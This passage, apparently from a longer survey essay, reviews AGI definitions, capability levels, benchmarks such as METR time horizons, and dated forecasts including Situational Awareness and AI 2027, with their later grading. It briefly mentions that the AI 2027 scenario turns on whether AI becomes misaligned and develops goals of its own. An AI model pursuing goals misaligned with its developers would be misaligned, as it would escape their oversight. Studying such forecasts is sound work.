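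Some of LeCun's earlier arguments have fared worse. In a 2022 interview he said that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text wouldn't learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody writes such things down. Within about a year, chatbots could correctly say what would happen to the object. In 2023 he argued that language models were doomed because their errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. With e at one in a thousand, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument assumes a model can never recover from a mistake. Models trained with reinforcement learning often correct their errors partway through an answer, and they now work through problems that take many more than 10,000 tokens.

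These failures weaken LeCun's reason for thinking a world model necessary. He treated each missing ability as evidence that the existing design could not have it, but several of those abilities appeared without the change he said they required. The failures don't refute his plan, since a world model might still be a better way to control a robot.

Language models, however, haven't been shown to learn after release in the way Sutton means. The closest example he and Javed discuss is the code editor Cursor, whose makers regularly update the weights of its autocomplete model with data from its users. Javed accepts this as continual learning but calls it inefficient. It works because thousands of people supply examples at once. When developers instead update a model after each example from one user, it starts to lose what it knew. Javed wants a model that can learn from one user without changing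 for everyone else.

Defenders of present designs can reply that the weights needn't change. A model can keep notes, search them and reread them, and its developers can release a new version every few months. Javed answers that some learning replaces the foundations. He mentions people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and at first can't walk, but who learn to walk again over two or three years by watching their feet. Notes seem unlikely to be enough for that kind of learning. It is unclear, though, how many jobs require anything so drastic, and notes may cover most of what an office worker learns in the first year.

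Part of this depends on how AGI is defined. As Fletcher and Khan point out, several researchers define intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited knowledge and resources, which almost rules out a model with fixed weights by definition. Under OpenAI's definition, only the work a system can do matters. But Sarma and colleagues found that even when people agree on what AGI means, have similar training and look at the same data, they still reach very different conclusions about when it will arrive.

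A fair test would be to give a system an unfamiliar job for a year, with no new version from its developers, and compare its progress with a new employee's. If the system kept up by using notes, the case for a new design would be much weaker. If it stopped improving after a month while the person kept improving, that would be evidence for Sutton's view.

His own programme is harder to judge. Javed says that a new approach will almost certainly perform worse than existing systems at first, and that the large companies can't accept that. This may be true, but it means that poor early results would not count against Oak Lab. However, Sutton hopes to solve continual deep learning in a couple of years, which outsiders can check by about the end of 2028.

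## Levels of general AI and how they are measured, 2023 to 2026

Sutton's plan concentrates on one missing ability, learning after release, but a general system needs many. The language models of 2023 were uneven in their abilities. GPT-4 could pass the American bar exam, yet it usually got the answer wrong when multiplying two four-digit numbers. Researchers and companies began to publish scales for placing such systems between narrow AI and AGI. At first they defined levels, and from 2025 they also tried to measure each ability separately.

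### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine definitions of AGI, including the Turing test and OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them:

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. Whether it is conscious is therefore irrelevant.
2. Judge both the range of its abilities and its skill at them.
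3. Require mental tasks, including learning new skills, but not physical ones.
4. Count what it can do in tests, even if nobody has deployed it.
5. Test it on tasks that people value in real life, even if these are harder to score.
6. Define stages along the way as well as an end point.

For the stages they took the levels of self-driving cars as their model.

| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
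|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator | Online marketplaces where people do small tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early program that moved imaginary blocks | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Virtuoso (later renamed Exceptional) | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
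| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the skill in question, so its English writing is rated against that of fluent writers. The choice of comparison group can change a rating by two levels. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported that the model scored at about the 90th percentile on the bar exam. Eric Martínez, in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), pointed out that this figure seemed to compare GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, when many candidates have already failed once. He put GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers and the 48th among those who passed. The same performance rates as Expert against the February candidates and just below Competent against those who passed.

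A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most mental tasks. In September 2023, leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging AGI overall. They thought that Competent AGI most closely matched most earlier definitions, and that OpenAI's charter described something nearer Level 4.

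The scale divides skill into six levels but breadth into only two, narrow and general. A program that did bookkeeping, payroll and tax law at Expert level and nothing else would not fit clearly into either category. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count, how many a system must pass, and whether any are compulsory. In one place they ask for "most" tasks, and in another they expect the share to be very high, though below 100%, so the threshold on a list of 100 tasks could be 51 or 95.

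Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree. They grade agents on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and combine the four grades into a profile. This removes the artificial line between narrow and general AI, although a contract or law that mentions AGI will still need one.

The open questions make it hard to rate the models of 2026. On a simple count of tasks, a leading model would probably be at least Competent AGI. But Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new skills a prerequisite for generality. If that means the system must keep the skills it learns, the same model might still be Emerging AGI.

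"Levels of AGI" puts autonomy on a separate scale, also with six levels, because people can choose how much freedom to give a capable system. At Level 0 a person does everything. At Levels 1 to 5 the AI is, in turn, a tool, such as a grammar checker; a consultant, which summarises documents on request; a collaborator on equal terms; an expert, which leads the work while a person guides it; and an agent, which works alone. Greater ability makes more autonomy possible but does not by itself make it wise. For example, a driving test will still require the candidate to steer even when cars can drive themselves anywhere.

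Morris and colleagues expected full autonomy to require AGI at Level 4 or 5. By early 2025, companies were selling "agents" built on models well below those levels. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, because few people would have said the agents on sale in 2025 were fully autonomous in Morris and colleagues' sense, which also requires acting as users intend without constant supervision and consulting them when needed.

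### OpenAI's levels and the order of events

OpenAI's July 2024 list has five levels on a single scale: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. The scale combines different kinds of properties, since "reasoner" describes an ability, "agent" a degree of autonomy, and "innovator" a kind of result. OpenAI planned to show the levels to investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024).

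A natural objection is that the five levels are different uses of AI, not successive steps. Many people can work for a week without supervision but couldn't solve a doctoral problem in physics, and a cleaning firm can run well without anyone who could solve one. If the levels don't depend on one another, AI need not reach them in order.

Judged by first appearances, Levels 2 to 4 arrived backwards. In December 2023 Google DeepMind published FunSearch, which paired a language model that wrote programs with a checker that threw out the bad ones. It found larger "cap sets" (collections of points with no three in a line) than mathematicians had known, which surely counts as aiding invention, OpenAI's Level 4. The start-up Cognition presented Devin, an agent for software work, in March 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September, and reported that it outscored people with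 doctorates on a set of hard science questions. (As Quartz relays the definition, a Level 2 system should match such a person who has no access to tools.)

The order of the levels fits the record better if a level counts only once systems are good at it. FunSearch does not meet that standard, because it needed people to set up each problem in a special form, and neither does Devin, which failed at most of the software repairs in its published test. Agents became useful for longer jobs in 2025, after the reasoning models. Training in reasoning had made models better at catching their own mistakes, which plausibly helped, because an agent that takes fifty steps has to notice if the twentieth went wrong. Large discoveries in mathematics came later still, but by then the levels overlapped. The team of agents that proved a case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in December 2026 was reasoning, acting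 and innovating in the same piece of work.

Level 5 fits the sequence least well. In spring 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, managing the stock, prices and customers. The shop lost money, partly because customers talked Claude into discounts. Almost any competent adult could have run this modest organisation better, yet that July other models reached gold-medal scores on Olympiad problems. Anthropic reported better results from a second trial in December, but the contrast supports the objection. OpenAI's levels follow the order in which people's achievements seem impressive, and machines had already departed from the order in which children develop abilities.

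Even the date for agents depends on how "agent" is defined. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the companies' definitions. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires a language model to direct its own process and use of tools. A program that follows a fixed script to book a restaurant table might meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

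### Alibaba's route to superintelligence

Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, went further in a conference speech in Hangzhou in September 2025. His goal was artificial superintelligence (ASI), which surpasses people and improves itself, and he described AGI as inevitable and only a beginning. In the English transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, his three stages are:

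1. **Emergence of intelligence, or learning from humans.** Models learn from the knowledge that people have put on the internet, and acquire conversation and reasoning.
2. **Autonomous action, or assisting humans.** Models use tools and write their own software, so they can carry out work in the digital and physical worlds.
3. **Self-iteration, or surpassing humans.** Models learn directly from the world's raw data and improve their own training and design.

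Wu placed the AI of 2025 in the second stage. Unlike OpenAI's list, his speech explains the order of the stages. As agents spread through factories, offices and laboratories, they encounter data that nobody has written down, and Wu thinks machines need that data to surpass the people they learn from. For example, a car company plans next year's model from customer surveys, but he expects that an AI with all the data from the cars themselves could design a far better one. The example is less convincing than the general point, because records of how people drive today's car may be poor evidence of what they would buy instead.

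The stages have no tests or dates, and AGI's place among them is unclear. That November, zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business site TMTPost that Wu gave the three stages different names: intelligent emergence, AGI and ASI. If the middle stage is the same in both versions, Wu thought the age of AGI had already begun when he gave the first speech. But he may have been using the names loosely.

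Wu's stages also overlap. In May 2025, four months before the speech, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had cut Gemini's training time by 1% by finding a faster way to do one of the calculations involved. Although the gain was small, this is the kind of self-iteration Wu reserves for Stage 3. Several AI companies now plan to automate much more of their research.

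In *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, Afra calls the speech the first serious case for superintelligence from a major Chinese technology company. An editor's note above the column suggests that Alibaba's rising share price probably explains more of the change in tone. Wu told the same audience that only five or six giant cloud platforms might survive worldwide, and that Alibaba was spending 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years to build one. All three of his stages would increase demand for such a platform.

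### Ten abilities and one total

None of these three scales came with a test. Morris and colleagues deliberately stopped short of proposing one, because they thought that choosing the tasks would take people from many fields. Hendrycks and colleagues attempted it two years later with their ten-ability test. The scores in each domain, out of ten, were:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
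| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities that are scored separately. Reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and one each for planning and adaptation. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and one on adaptation, which involves inferring a card-sorting rule from feedback of "right" or "wrong". In memory retrieval, it scored four of the six points for producing ideas and names quickly, but none of the four for avoiding invented facts, for which a sample question is about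 Napoleon's strategy in a South African campaign that never took place.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can grade a new model with the best tests available at the time. However, two graders may disagree.

The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models, but all of the gain came from seven domains. Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve at all, and they account for 23 of the 43 points still missing. At the same overall pace, the score would reach 100% in early 2029, but only if these three domains began to improve. Hendrycks and colleagues said only that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

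The equal weights are also open to question. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage. Its speed earns nine points, as many as an equally good memory would, and Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information should count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which is hard to reconcile with a score that adds the parts together. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), from the same month, proposes a different way to combine the same domain scores.

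Two hypothetical systems show how much the method matters. One scores 95 out of 100 in nine domains and 5 in the tenth, long-term memory storage, while the other scores 70 in all ten.

| Way of combining the ten scores | Uneven system | Even system |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (add them and divide by ten) | 86 | 70 |
| Geometric mean (multiply them and take the tenth root) | 71 | 70 |
| Harmonic mean (divide ten by the sum of 1/score) | 34 | 70 |
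| Minimum | 5 | 70 |

The same uneven system is well ahead on the first row and far behind on the last. Which measure to use depends on whether the system's strengths can make up for its weakness. If a firm can give it only jobs that need no memory and keep people for the rest, the average is a fair guide to its value. The minimum is a better guide for a firm that wants it to take over an account manager's whole job. OpenAI's definition allows some unevenness because it covers most paid work rather than all of it, but a definition based on human versatility allows little, and GPT-5's minimum is zero.

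### Profiles and human baselines

Google DeepMind's next proposal, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), gives no total score. Three of the people behind it also worked on the 2023 levels. It divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several of these. Speed isn't on the list because it depends partly on hardware, but the team would still record it.

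Their procedure has three steps. Evaluators give the system a wide range of private, independently checked tasks for each faculty. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, they calculate the percentage of people the system beats in each faculty and publish the ten results as a profile with margins of error.

The people in the sample are adults with at least a secondary education, chosen to represent the population. This is a lower standard than the skilled adults used in 2023, since someone who knows more law than the median adult may still be a very poor lawyer. In another way the standard is higher than it looks. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half the sample, but hardly any individual would be above the median in all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only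 one person in 1,024 would be. People who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others, so the true share is larger, but it must be far below half.

The two groups also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long inputs as ways of hiding a poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They acknowledge that if a system looks up a historical date online, the question tests its ability to search rather than its memory. The two approaches could give very different memory scores to a model that keeps notes, so the dispute over whether notes can replace learning also affects how memory should be scored.

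So far this is only a design for a measurement, and the profiles in the paper describe three invented systems. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and they say researchers still have to show how a weakness in a given faculty affects real work.

### How benchmarks stop working

Even a good test may become too easy for newer models. In July 2025 Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, some of which could take a specialist weeks. The best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

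That took 14 months, which is fast even for this field. Sarma and colleagues found that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. A test is especially likely to saturate quickly if most of its questions are about equally hard, because once a model can answer one of them, it can soon answer nearly all. A roadmap can still use benchmarks as milestones, but it needs new ones almost as often as the companies release new models.

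Test questions can also leak into the training data, which researchers call contamination. In 2024 researchers at Scale AI wrote roughly a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics. Some models scored noticeably lower on the new problems, though the leading models' scores barely fell. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repairs from public projects, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the original repairs from memory. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions to detect contamination.

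Private questions also help, as long as they stay private. OpenAI paid for the original FrontierMath problems and could see most of them with their solutions. Epoch did not disclose this funding and access until December 2024. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and Epoch kept some of them from OpenAI as a check.

Even an uncontaminated test can measure the wrong thing. Some faults are plain errors. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified also found tasks whose automatic checks rejected correct repairs, so a better programmer could not have scored higher on them. Other faults come from using tests made for people. Repeating a long string of digits usually shows that a person has a good working memory in general, but it doesn't show this for a computer, because any computer can store digits. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that psychologists' tests might not be valid for machines,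 two years before Hendrycks and colleagues built a score from such tests.

FrontierMath has held up rather well as a predictor of mathematical research ability. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems, which is the kind of work the benchmark was supposed to predict. Its problems have answers that a program can check, so a model can score full marks without writing a proof or choosing a question worth asking. High scores were much easier to dismiss for that reason in 2025, before AI systems had proved those theorems.

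The evidence is more mixed for ordinary paid work. Two research teams published tests based on such work in autumn 2025. In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compared models' work with that of experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, and judged the best model's work as good or better in almost half the cases. In the Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, the best agent completed 2.5% of freelance projects to a standard that a client would accept. GDPval's tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, while many of the freelance projects were longer and involved video, architecture or 3D design. Using OpenAI's definition of AGI, a reader that autumn could have concluded from GDPval that AGI was close, or from the Remote Labor Index that it was very far away. Scores on both tests have risen since.

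## Dated scenarios and how they have fared, 2024 to 2026

A score on GDPval or the Remote Labor Index measures what AI systems can do at one point in time. To forecast a date for AGI from such scores, a forecaster must also assume how fast the systems will improve. Two widely read works stated their assumptions and attached years to them. Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and the scenario *AI 2027* followed in April 2025. Both gave 2027 as a likely time for AI to take over the work of AI researchers, so readers can now check many of their predictions for the years before then.

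### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on methods for controlling very capable AI. In his essay, he compared GPT-2 (2019) to a preschooler and GPT-4 (2023) to a smart high-school student. He then estimated how many orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, of effective compute separated the two models, and asked when developers would add that many again.

| Source of the gain | Orders of magnitude, 2019–2023 | Expected, 2023–2027 |
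|---|---|---|
| More compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 3–6 |

He thought that compute and algorithms were each improving by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. Together, they would improve by four orders of magnitude in four years. His best guess was about five, or a 100,000-fold increase.

Aschenbrenner called the third source of gains "unhobbling", or removing handicaps that keep a model from using abilities it already has. Developers had done this when they turned raw text predictors into chatbots and let them write out their reasoning. He expected them to also give models a working memory of each project, the use of a computer, and time to think. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning, about as much as a person thinks in a few minutes. A model that could use millions could work on a problem for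 the equivalent of months. He had no single figure for these gains, so he added them on top of the total in the table.

In "Situational Awareness" (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. He expected automated researchers to then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and superintelligence to follow by the end of the decade.

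Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude is easy to follow and check, but the step from there to school ages is much weaker. Scaling laws link compute to loss, and nobody has a formula that converts loss into years of schooling. He had only a handful of models to compare, and it isn't clear what level is as far above a high-school student as a high-school student is above a preschooler.

His forecast about handicaps was the most impressive part. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 three months after the essay appeared, and within a year companies were selling agents that operate a computer.

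A scorecard from mid-2026 grades eight of his predictions. It rates three as on track: the growth of effective compute, the surge in spending on data centres, and models that outperform college graduates at knowledge work. For the last of these it cites a score of about 83% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on GDPval. It leaves two predictions open and finds two too early to grade. The clear miss is Aschenbrenner's expectation that freely available models would fade as American companies kept their methods secret. Chinese developers instead released open models that were only about three to six months behind the leaders. This error matters because his case for guarding model weights like state secrets assumed that secrecy would give the United States a lasting lead. (The scorecard's author, who drafted it with a lot of help from Claude, conceded to a critic that "wrong" was a close call, since the very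 best models are still proprietary.)

The most important prediction, that AI could do a researcher's job, was one of the two still unresolved. As of mid-2026, the grader had seen no system carry out a whole research project on its own, but the deadline for Aschenbrenner's prediction is the end of 2027.

### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner had outlined. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, already had a good record with this kind of forecast. In 2021 he wrote an account of the years to 2026, and his co-author Scott Alexander says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who missed its date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". The team wrote the new scenario one period at a time until they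 reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

The story follows a fictional company called OpenBrain. In mid-2025 its agents are unreliable but useful. Late that year it trains Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research, using 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, 200 times as many as GPT-4. In 2027 it passes four milestones:

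| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story | Speed of AI research (people alone = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any programming task that the company's best engineer can do, faster and more cheaply | March | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best human AI researcher | August | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far beyond the best human's | November | 250 |
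| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task, far better than the best person at it | December | 2,000 |

To estimate the gaps between milestones, the team first asked how long each would take if people did all the research themselves. Its central answers were about 4, 19 and 95 years. It then divided these times by the speed-up from AI, which grows during each gap. If the speed-up rises smoothly from m<sub>1</sub> to m<sub>2</sub> by the same percentage for each unit of progress, a gap that would take people H years takes

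T = H × (1/m<sub>1</sub> − 1/m<sub>2</sub>) / ln(m<sub>2</sub>/m<sub>1</sub>)

The first gap takes 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or about 0.4 years, close to the five months in the story. The second takes three and a half months and the third about two. In total, 118 years of human research take about ten months.

If all the speed-ups were half as large, the ten months would become twenty. The human times are also judgements, since nobody has data on how long people would need to get from an excellent AI researcher to a superintelligent one.

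The team did not expect events to follow the story closely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that they chose what they thought most likely for the large questions, such as timing and whether the AI would be misaligned, but then had to fill in details that were individually unlikely. They gave the AI's particular goals in the story a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

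Many readers also took the title of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. The team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, which is different from the median, the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. When the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. If a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years, the most likely year is 2027, but the running total doesn't reach 50% until 2029. Forecasts of AGI usually have this shape because AGI could arrive decades after the most likely year but only a few years before it. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website to explain the difference.

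### METR's time-horizon trend

The team used two methods to estimate when the superhuman coder would arrive. The first started from RE-Bench, a set of tasks in AI research engineering. The team estimated when agents would reach the top scores, then added time for what the test leaves out, such as very large programs and work without quick feedback. The second method extended the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds half the time.

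Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR had introduced this measure a few weeks earlier in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They used 170 tasks in software and research. The shortest were single decisions that take a programmer about a second, and the longest would take an expert 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). They timed people with relevant expertise on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which keeps one very slow person from distorting the result. They found each AI model's horizon from its fitted curve, then drew a line through the horizons of successive models on a logarithmic scale.

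The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, reached about 50 minutes. A later version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. At an 80% success rate, the horizons were about a fifth as long.

With this trend, a forecaster can calculate when agents will be able to handle a month's work. Start with a horizon of one hour in March 2025 and aim for 167 hours, roughly a working month. The number of doublings needed is

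log<sub>2</sub>(167 / 1) ≈ 7.4

The doublings take about 52 months at seven months each. But the doubling time seemed to have fallen to about four months in 2024, and at that rate they take under 30 months.

| Doubling time | Projected horizon in September 2026 | Date for 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 hours | Mid-2029 |
| 4 months | 23 hours | September 2027 |

The faster rate has been much closer. Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40. Less than two months later, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, and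 Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that by November GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. If the model's horizon was 40 hours when OpenAI released it in September, two more doublings at that rate would bring agents to a working month in spring 2027.

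### What the horizon leaves out

An agent with a horizon of 167 hours could not necessarily replace an employee for a month. METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. The people who did them were new to each project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. It has seen similar exponential trends in other fields, but expects the horizons for different kinds of paid work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

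The original tasks also became too easy. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, its new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. But the larger set still had few tasks long enough to test the best models, and the human completion times for some of the long tasks were estimated rather than measured. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

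*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), the METR update behind the November figures, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One task asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter for *AI 2027* because the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher depends on judgement about which experiments are worth running.

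Even on software tasks, successive doublings of the time horizon may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth in 2023 and 2024, when leading models crossed this range, may therefore have been less impressive than it looked. This argument doesn't apply to the growth since then, which has been faster and on harder tasks.

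The human timings are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, since a systematic error in the timings could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. In the worked example, an error of that size equals 1.2 doublings and would move the date by about five months at the faster rate or eight at the slower one. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR happened to time stronger people on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

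### The dispute over the timeline model

In June 2025 a writer who uses the name titotal published a long critique of the model that *AI 2027* used to date the superhuman coder. It concentrated on one assumption. The team thought there was a good chance that horizons would grow faster than exponentially, and in that version of the model each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, the total for all later growth is

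d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d

With a first doubling of four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting length. The model is therefore surprisingly insensitive to what AI can do today. The horizon takes about 24 months to reach 167 hours if it starts at one hour, and 39 months if it starts at one second. Starting with a horizon 3,600 times shorter thus delays the result by only 15 months. If every doubling took four and a half months, the delay would be more than four years.

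The team had two reasons to expect acceleration. An agent that can already do a month's work may need few new skills to do two months' work, and a machine that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon by definition. But titotal answered that these reasons don't justify choosing this particular curve, and that many others could fit the few data points available in 2025. titotal also found that a graph the team had shared did not match the model's usual output, and that the forecast for RE-Bench depended on a guess about the highest possible score.

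The authors accepted several of these points. They apologised for the graph, dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth, and agreed that RE-Bench might not belong in the model. They defended the guessed maximum as better than no estimate and still considered acceleration plausible. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model, and the team replaced the model in December.

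The mathematical criticism was correct, and the team should not have relied so heavily on a curve with that property. Later data have been more consistent with the team's general expectation of acceleration, as the doubling time fell from about 210 days to 135 and then to roughly 110. But the trend could instead have changed only once, to a steeper exponential in 2024, when developers began to train models to reason. In that case, a forecaster would have no reason to expect the doubling time to shorten further.

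### How the predictions have fared

AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to write AI 2027, graded its own forecasts for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that progress on quantitative measures ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the events it had described were on schedule.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
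| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Value of the leading company reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the authors combined the results. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. But 7 of the 15 predictions concerned compute, so the authors grouped them by category first, which was sensible and also lowered their own score.

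The measures behind this average differed widely. The slowest was the speed-up that AI gives to AI research, which matters most to the rest of the scenario. A critic pointed out that the authors' own estimate of this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted for that time. The authors explained that their starting figure for early 2025 had been too high. METR's controlled trial that year had even found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools.

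The mistaken graph that titotal noticed also affected the grading. METR's horizon at 80% success was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run in which a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the graph.

If everything continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the story places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. (January 2027 is 21 months after publication, and 21 months divided by 0.65 is about 32 months.) The authors expected growth in compute and staff to slow down, so they adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

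An independent tracker follows 53 of the scenario's predictions. In 2026 it rated 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as "emerging" and 9 as not yet testable. At least on track, then, were 27 of the 53, or 51%. Excluding the "emerging" and not yet testable predictions raises the share to 87%, so the headline figure is hard to interpret without knowing how strong the evidence for the "emerging" predictions is. The person who runs the tracker noticed that predictions about danger tended to come true earlier than predictions about ability. For example, an AI with exceptional hacking skills appears in the scenario in early 2027, but Anthropic reported in spring 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws.

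By August 2026 the authors estimated the overall pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. They considered the mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss because they saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. Their worst numerical forecast was for a survey measure of how much the public cared about AI, which had hardly changed.

### Forecasts revised in both directions

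Kokotajlo and Lifland have published their changes of mind more fully than most forecasters. The table shows their medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. The dates come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, except those for April 2026. Those are estimated by applying the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and Lifland reported that month.

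| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
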